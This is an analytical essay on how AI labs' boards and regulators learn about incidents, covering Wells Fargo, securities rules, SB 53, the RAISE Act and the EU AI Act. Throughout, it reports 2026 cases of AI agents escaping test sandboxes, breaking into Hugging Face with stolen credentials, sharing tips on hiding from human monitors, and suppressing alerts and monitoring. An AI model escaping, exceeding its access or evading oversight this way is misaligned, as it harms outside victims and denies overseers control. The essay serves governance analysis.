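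The directors were very critical of the presentation, and over the following months the bank hired two outside firms to examine its sales practices and the harm to customers. In December, two directors told Stumpf that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division effectively. But although the directors had come to doubt the presenter, board members still thought the bank had dismissed around 230 people when a committee set Tolstedt's pay for the previous year in February 2016.

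In September 2016 the bank settled with the City Attorney and two federal regulators. The directors learned from one of the settlements that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs over sales violations in a little more than five years. They had not known the total, but they should have known the scale, because in May the board's audit committee had received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015, which added up to 2,287.

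Managers had also underestimated the problem for years. Risk, legal and audit staff tended to see the abuses as minor infractions, partly because they counted only financial harm to customers, such as fees. In February 2015, less than three months before the City Attorney sued, a risk report to the board's committee lowered the rating for sales practices from high to medium risk.

Directors who investigate why nobody told them about a problem have an obvious interest in blaming managers. Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyers' advice, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). Bloxham argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) that the investigation failed to meet any of its stated goals, including finding the root causes. The directors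 did concede that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. Their account of the managers' motives deserves some caution, but the deleted figure and the internal counts are much harder to dispute.

The case also exposes a weakness in the theory of disclosure. The risk committee had asked for the number of dismissals and knew that managers could find it, so in Dye's terms p (the probability that managers have the information) was close to 1, and silence would have looked terrible. But the managers could avoid silence without revealing the full number, because they had a smaller true number that seemed to answer the question.

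A director at an AI lab could easily be in the same position. If she asks how many times agents have escaped and hears "three", that may be the count for one evaluation, one month, or only the cases in which the agent reached another company. She should ask what the number covers, who produced it, and whether anyone has a larger count. Ideally she would ask the person who keeps the count.

### What securities law adds

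Once a lab's shares trade publicly in the United States, its early accounts of an incident are also statements to investors. Three sets of SEC rules are most relevant to those accounts.

First American broke the rule on disclosure controls. The rule requires a listed company to have procedures to ensure that information it must disclose is recorded and reported on time, and that it reaches senior management. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify that they have evaluated these procedures. In Dye's model, the rule raises p, which leaves a silent company less protection. But the rule is mainly about informing the people who approve the company's filings, so a lab could comply by telling its chief executive and its lawyers about an incident without telling the whole board.

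Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars a company from giving important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, without also telling the public. The company must tell the public at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate, and generally within 24 hours or by the start of the next trading day if it is accidental. Companies may still brief people who owe them a duty of confidence or who expressly agree to keep the information secret.

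This rule protects investors, not directors, from unequal treatment. It does not stop a lab from informing a regulator, an evaluator or the owner of a server its model has entered, unless the recipient is also an investor. It also does not require the lab to inform any of them.

The third rule, from 2023, requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay this decision after staff discover the incident. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing for reasons of national security or public safety.

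If a company judges an incident to be of low importance, the reporting period may therefore never begin. The rule also defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and the information on them, so a lab whose model breaks into somebody else's server might have nothing to report, however bad the damage there. The Hugging Face attack would be less clear-cut, because OpenAI's agents had also taken administrator control of a service inside OpenAI.

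Even if OpenAI had been a listed company and had judged the attack to be material on July 20, its filing would not have been due until July 24, three days after its actual announcement. The filing also might not have revealed the earlier warning signs, because the rule requires companies to describe the timing of the incident but not when their staff first noticed something odd.

Under the rule, a company that lacks some of the required facts when it files must say so, and must amend the filing within four business days of establishing them. Because the first version is openly provisional, a later correction looks less like an admission of error. A lab could do the same in reports to its board by listing what it does not yet know and giving a date for the next version.

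### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic filed for its listing on October 26, 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). Its shares began trading on November 19. Alphabet and Meta were already listed, and SpaceX, which owns the lab that makes the Grok models, went public in June. OpenAI, the company with the best-documented incident, has delayed its plans to list, so the rules on disclosure controls, selective disclosure and cyber filings do not yet apply to it.

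The listing also settled who chooses Anthropic's directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, while the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote. Public shareholders cannot outvote the Trust or the co-founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

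If a company's first account of an incident is misleading, shareholders could sue for securities fraud. They would sue on their own behalf, so they would not have to show that asking the board to act would have been futile, as they would in a claim that directors neglected their oversight duty. They would generally have to prove that the account was materially misleading, that the company gave it knowingly or recklessly, and that it cost them money.

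Anthropic's registration document, the S-1, is a first account. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. Anthropic warns that a significant safety incident at any AI company could harm its own business. It also warns that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company admits making judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee they will be right.

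Warnings like these mostly protect the company, since investors cannot easily complain about a risk it described. But they can mislead if they present something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a flaw in Google+, its former social network, that had exposed users' data, but it went on telling investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over those statements.

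Anthropic seems to have avoided the most obvious version of this mistake. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. The next incident will be a harder test. Because Anthropic has told investors that safety failures could damage its business, it will have difficulty arguing that a serious failure was of no interest to them.

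Anthropic could still argue that a particular incident was too small to disclose. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, so an intrusion that cost it $50 million would amount to less than 0.01 percent of its value. Lawyers also consider effects that are harder to measure, such as damage to the company's reputation, but Anthropic's size makes an intrusion less likely to be judged important, even one that could ruin the small company whose server the model entered.

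Listing may also give a cautious company lawyer a new reason to limit who hears about an incident. Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion and supply it with computing power. If a model escaped onto one of their networks, Anthropic would need to warn the affected company quickly, and under Regulation FD it should already have a confidentiality agreement that covers the warning. Anthropic let non-founder employees sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, but employees who know about a serious unannounced incident cannot lawfully trade on it.

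Limiting who is told would be a mistake if it left out directors or the safety staff who could recognise a pattern. Directors already owe the company a duty of confidence, and Anthropic can ban staff from trading for a few weeks without withholding the information from them.

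## What the law requires labs to report, and to whom

Securities law protects investors, while newer laws require AI developers to report dangerous incidents to governments, whether or not their shares are publicly traded. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. No US federal law clearly requires a lab to report that a model has escaped. Fischer and Presta write that no escape so far has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident.

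| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition | Serious incident |
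| Start of the clock | Discovery | The company's decision that an incident has occurred | Awareness that the model was involved, under the code of practice |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or police or a similar authority for the 24-hour report | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
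| Must the board hear? | Only about reports made through the anonymous internal channel | No such rule apparent | No deadline, but the code calls for board-level oversight of risk |

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and the same definition as the other two states.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

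- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk (one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

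The 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The law does not specify whether staff discover an incident when they first see it or when they understand it, and at OpenAI the two were 55 days apart. The report can be very short. It needs a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and a note on whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

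The state keeps these reports out of public records, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for failing to report. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small relative to OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue.

SB 53 does not require a company to tell its board about a critical safety incident. The only reports it requires companies to share with directors come through an anonymous channel, which large developers must provide for employees who work on the risk of such incidents. An employee can use the channel to report in good faith the same dangers and violations that the law protects her from being dismissed for reporting. The company must update her every month and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except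 any she has accused of wrongdoing.

If a tester uses the channel, her report must eventually reach the directors, but if she only tells her manager, the law does not require anyone to inform them. Quarterly reporting is also slow during an incident. If somebody had used the channel on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation, the report could lawfully have reached the directors as late as September.

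Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. No provision requires them to show these summaries to their directors.

### New York and Illinois

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out, but a company may have more control over when it begins. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote that the 72 hours run from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, but they were writing before the legislature passed its final amendments. If that wording survived, the 72 hours do not begin while the company is still deciding whether an incident has occurred.

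Davis Polk says a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, so a financial regulator will be responsible for model safety reports. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, as in California. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office will publish aggregated information every year from 2028.

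*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises some state laws for restricting what officials may share about models that companies use internally. A warning about national security is of little use if the state agency that receives it, in Illinois for example, cannot pass it on.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

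The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of 2025 that companies can use to show compliance, gives numbers of days. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

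- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A company that has not resolved the incident must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign.

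The code does more than the American laws to give directors a role. Signatories should assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and have someone assure that body that the company's risk procedures are adequate. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appears to be such a body. Companies should report a cyberattack to the AI Office within five days, but the code sets no deadline for telling the committee about an incident, so the company's own procedures determine when directors are told.

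### Does the Hugging Face attack count?

The attack falls outside three of the four categories in the states' definition because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena examine the remaining category, deception, element by element.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Or they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking inside a sandbox and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, did not account for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did limited financial damage and was far less severe than an event that kills 50 people.

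KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena instead on this point. It excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception of the company that runs it.

The argument for reporting is also stronger than Arnold and Llerena acknowledge. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. An official could reasonably conclude that a model that has done this once on a small scale has shown a higher risk of doing it on a large one. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that almost any improvement in a model's abilities would then count.

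Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the agents' message board. Other incidents fit the deception category better. On the German wiki, agents shared tips on hiding from human monitors, and in October OpenAI reported that agents had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. Even for these incidents, somebody would have to show a greater risk of catastrophe, which usually takes the kind of investigation that a report is meant to start.

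If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have met every deadline for telling the public authorities. It linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced this publicly on July 21. Counting from July 20, the deadline would have been July 23 in New York (72 hours), July 25 under the European code (five days) and August 4 in California (15 days). The announcement probably contained most of what California requires in a report, so the legal duty would have added little to what outsiders knew that week. A California report would not have had to include the earlier warning signs.

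In Europe, one disagreement among lawyers is whether the attack was a serious incident. It caused no death or disruption of critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether stolen credentials amount to serious harm to property. Exposing Europeans' personal data might breach fundamental rights rules, but Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks exposed none. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

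The European Commission and some members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman told The New Indian Express (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*) that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

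The Commission's position makes practical sense, because a hacked server's owner suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But the position is harder to support from the text of the law, which exempts research before a product's release. The Commission may be able to avoid the question in OpenAI's case, because one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. OpenAI could answer that the agents ran mostly on the other model.

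### The EU inquiry

An official said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, that presumably means before its July 21 announcement. The SSC may not have heard about the attack until July 24, so officials in Brussels may have known before OpenAI's own directors.

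Soares reports that OpenAI models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not send the AI Office the report the Act required. OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to August 29, less than a month after the Office gained the power to enforce the rules. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel that advises the Office, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was investigating Anthropic and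 OpenAI. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to the summary of the Euronews report in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The reported questions covered how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments, but not what the directors knew.

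In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales, but it has not found that either company broke the law. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It could then make its case without showing that the attack was a serious incident, though OpenAI and Anthropic could still invoke the research exemption.

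### The California subpoena

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need a critical safety incident to demand documents from OpenAI. He served a subpoena at the end of September in an inquiry that covers the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's other security incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office also invited anyone with information to come forward, which gives OpenAI's staff another way to contact it.

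After California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, the company's spokesman told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Six weeks later, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of stonewalling.

A subpoena can cover e-mails, drafts and board papers from the months before an incident, whereas SB 53 requires only a short description of the incident afterward. But an attorney general has to know enough to issue a subpoena, and Bonta opened his investigation only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public. He would have had more trouble investigating an escape that no victim noticed.

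Other officials have also had to ask for information. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is examining several labs, and that Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states seeking information about the attack. OpenAI may therefore have to answer similar questions many times, and each official may receive a slightly different account.

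### Voluntary promises

After the wiki incident became public in September, OpenAI promised to develop criteria for when and how to report such cases, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). OpenAI also adopted voluntary reporting targets of six and twelve business days that month.

These targets are in business days, so six days means at least eight calendar days and twelve means at least sixteen. Even the shorter target exceeds the European code's five days for a cyberattack, and the longer one exceeds California's 15 days. The targets could still improve on OpenAI's record, since it took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

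OpenAI can abandon a voluntary target at any time, but it could make one binding under SB 53 by writing it into its safety framework. The law requires large developers to publish a framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't comply with it. OpenAI could later remove the target, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29. CBS News describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for an outside auditor and a board committee.

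The accord gives directors a role that the American reporting laws mostly leave out, but it isn't legally binding. It appears to set no deadline for reporting an incident to the committee or the auditor. OpenAI already had a safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so another promise to have one changes little unless the company also promises to keep the committee informed.

### What aviation and hospitals learned

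On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident at the same place six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning TWA's.

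The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before passing anything on. The FAA agreed not to use the reports against the people who wrote them, except for crimes or accidents, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

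That number shows that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient, but not how many accidents the reports prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. A change of law in Denmark gives a cleaner comparison. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, reports that air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before Denmark made reporting confidential and protected them from punishment, and more than 900 in the first year after. The number of incidents had not risen sixtyfold, so nearly all of them must previously have gone unreported.

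Hospitals are a less encouraging example. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined cases in which doctors reviewing medical records had found that Medicare patients were harmed in hospital. The inspector general's office asked the hospitals whether their staff had reported those cases internally. All the hospitals had reporting systems, but the systems had captured only about 14 percent of the harm.

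Administrators said that in roughly three fifths of all the cases, staff had not seen the event as something to report. In another quarter, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Fear was not the main explanation administrators gave, though they might prefer not to admit that their staff were afraid. Still, their main explanation resembles what happened at OpenAI in May, when a team saw the agents' messages and did not recognise them as a warning.

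The inspector general could measure what was missing only because he had the medical records. The equivalent records at AI labs are their test logs. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found the three break-ins by its own models, according to Hardwareluxx. A regulator that relied on incident reports alone could not have found them.

### Would broader duties backfire?

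Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt. One objection is that regulators would get too many reports to read. Előd Takáts made this argument formally in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), about banks' duty to report suspicious transactions. If the fine for missing a suspicious transaction is high enough, a bank will report nearly everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

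AI regulators are a long way from being overwhelmed by reports. If six labs each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total that Bonta alleges OpenAI has admitted, the AI Office would receive 480 reports. The office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. If ten of them worked on these reports, each would handle about one a week. However, a case like the Hugging Face one could occupy all ten for months, and the number of incidents may grow quickly as labs run more agents.

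The over-reporting in Takáts' model also depends on heavy fines. California's maximum fine of $1 million is unlikely to make a large lab report everything. A European fine of 3 percent of annual sales might, so the AI Office has more reason to state clearly what it does not want reported.

Reporting rules may discourage companies from keeping records. If a report is due only after a company determines that it has had a "critical safety incident", a cautious lawyer will advise staff not to use that term in writing. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only when it has made an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company can report less by assessing less. SB 53 has some of this weakness, since it requires summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. But a developer must at least publish how it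 assesses that risk and follow what it publishes.

Labs have an advantage over hospitals because their systems automatically record much of what happens. An engineer can avoid calling something a loss of control, but the logs will still show that a model connected to a computer outside its sandbox. A duty to report such connections would leave less room for careful wording than one that depends on deception or catastrophic risk, though it would also cover many harmless connections. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice first and details later, and report less urgent matters periodically. A lab could then report a break-in within days and list the harmless connections every few months.

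Aviation's experience also suggests separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. Europe combines these roles in the AI Office, which receives incident reports and investigates the companies that send them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports there, but may pass them to other state agencies. An AI company that has broken into someone's computer deserves less leniency than a pilot who misheard an instruction, and no regulator should promise it immunity. The engineer who noticed the break-in, or caused it by misconfiguring a sandbox, is much more like the pilot and deserves more leniency than the company.

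## Arrangements meant to give the board and outsiders the same facts

The reporting laws require labs to inform government offices, but they mostly leave each company to decide how to inform its own directors. A lab can improve on that with arrangements other industries already use, such as internal audit. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

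None of these arrangements closes all four kinds of information gap. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each would help at a lab that ran it well.

| Arrangement | Nobody recognises the fact | Somebody withholds it | It arrives late | It arrives softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A little | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety chief with a direct line to directors | No | A little | Yes | Yes |
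| Board committee with its own staff | A little | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Written triggers | Yes | A little | Yes | A little |
| Log of who was told what, and when | No | A little | A little | Yes |
| Regulators meeting directors alone | No | Yes | No | A little |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | A little | No | Yes |

### Internal audit and a safety chief

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the executives whose work they check. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that labs should have internal auditors. He thought they could find safety procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

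An auditor at a lab could take a month of security alerts and check who received each one and whether the board papers described the same event. This would expose a withheld or softened report, though perhaps months later. The auditor would spot a danger that everyone else had missed only if she understood AI agents well, and most auditors trained in finance or computer security rather than AI.

Wells Fargo is a discouraging precedent. Its auditors played down the unauthorised accounts, and its directors received accurate dismissal figures but missed their significance. Having auditors report directly to the board is of little use if neither the auditors nor the directors see why a figure matters.

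A safety chief with a direct line would meet the directors regularly without the chief executive in the room. Warnings would go through one handover instead of several, so they should arrive sooner and closer to their original wording. But the directors would depend on one person's judgement. If she never hears about the agents' messages, or decides they are harmless, she won't tell the directors about them. She also needs protection from the chief executive, for instance a rule that only the board can dismiss her. Twitter fired its head of security, Peiter Zatko, even though he attended board meetings.

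The best evidence comes from banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. These measures are a crude guide to whether directors heard warnings, and well-run banks may be more likely to have their risk officer report to the board.

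### What the labs' frameworks promise

Few AI companies commit to either arrangement in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

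The median score for risk governance, which includes board oversight and audit, was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that criterion, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without much detail.

A company that matched the best score any competitor achieved on each governance criterion would reach 75 percent. The gap between the median score and this combined best score was larger for governance than for any other part of the assessment. Labs can't easily blame the gap on immature science, since other industries have employed auditors and risk officers for decades.

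These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ, that they checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involved judgement. A large company may well have internal auditors that its AI framework never mentions. It could also describe board oversight in its framework but tell the board nothing. The assessment predates the incidents of 2026, so it is better evidence of what the labs were willing to promise than of what their directors know now.

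### The SSC's two delays and its missing staff

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain finds it encouraging that the committee could use its powers. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the delays it requested caused them little disruption. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which models the committee delayed and for how long.

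The committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own, although the nonprofit has hired people for grantmaking and general operations. This hampers them less before a release, when they can read the file and ask for more time, than when an agent does something odd in a sandbox over a weekend and nobody has prepared a file.

Two or three engineers working for the committee could read the company's incident tracker every morning. On June 27 they would have seen the on-call staff's own description of the agents' activity, and they might have connected it with what another team had noticed in May. Executives could still keep an incident out of the tracker, so the engineers would need access to the underlying alerts too.

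The committee should hire its own staff. The 2025 agreements require the company to supply the nonprofit with the people it reasonably needs, but an engineer on loan may expect to return to working for the managers she has been checking. The nonprofit can afford to hire its own people because, according to the critics, its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September.

The scope of the committee's job is also unclear. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security" or published the board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority. If OpenAI's interpretation excludes sandbox escapes, adding staff won't give the committee authority over them.

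### Written triggers and a log

A written trigger is a rule that a particular event must be reported to a particular person within a set time. It is the easiest way to deal with facts whose importance nobody recognises, because staff can report an event without understanding it. Suppose OpenAI had required staff to tell the SSC within 24 hours about any unapproved internet connection from a sandbox. The team that saw such connections around May 26 would have had to report them by May 27, 45 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A trigger would also have taken away staff's choice about whether to report. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, complains that staff who noticed the agents' activity decided not to report it up the chain.

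The labs' existing triggers mostly concern what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI had also said it would update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without doing so, according to Not For Private Gain. The threshold had an effect, since OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, but staff had to improvise the safeguards that the framework was meant to specify in advance.

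Triggers also fail when nobody anticipated the event. A rule written in April might well have covered unapproved internet access, but probably not agents leaving each other notes. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If triggers are too broad, directors will get so many notices that they stop reading them. A lab could start with a few events that are rare and clearly serious, such as a model entering another organisation's computer.

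A log would record who was told about an incident, when, and in what words. If a tester reported that a model had read a file on another company's server, and the board paper mentioned only improvements to test infrastructure, the log would keep both so that readers could see what was left out. It can't record a danger that nobody noticed, and it helps mainly after an incident, although managers who know that an auditor will read their summaries have a reason to write better ones.

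No lab is known to publish such a log, and its effect at an AI company is untested. In the Blue Bell case, a stockholder showed what one can reveal by comparing board minutes with listeria tests. The critics who ask OpenAI to disclose how it kept the SSC informed as incidents came to light are requesting a small part of what such a log would contain, though OpenAI may not have kept one.

### Two readings of the Preparedness team's end

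The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams handle separate risks.

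On a pessimistic reading, no single team now has all the information. TNW counts the Preparedness team as the third safety group OpenAI has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to a narrower role after about five months in the job.

The optimistic reading of the change is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better and hear about problems sooner. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in August, so someone at the company could still stop work after the change.

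The Preparedness team existed in May and June, when staff saw the agents' messages, so having a central team was clearly not enough. But the signs were scattered across a training run, a software service and a cybersecurity evaluation, and specialists in separate teams would find it harder to connect them. How much the directors learn now depends largely on whether Jain sees the combined evidence and can take it to them herself.

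### Regulators who meet directors alone

Under the Basel Committee's international principles, bank supervisors should keep in contact with a bank's non-executive directors as well as its managers. In a meeting without executives, supervisors can ask the directors what they have heard about a problem and compare the answers with their own information.

California and Delaware could try private meetings with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee without a new law. Leaders of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company already have to meet regularly with the attorneys general's staff, and those officials could ask to spend part of each meeting with the committee alone. This would help most when executives have told the regulators something they kept from the board, or the reverse, but it wouldn't uncover facts that neither the regulators nor the board have.

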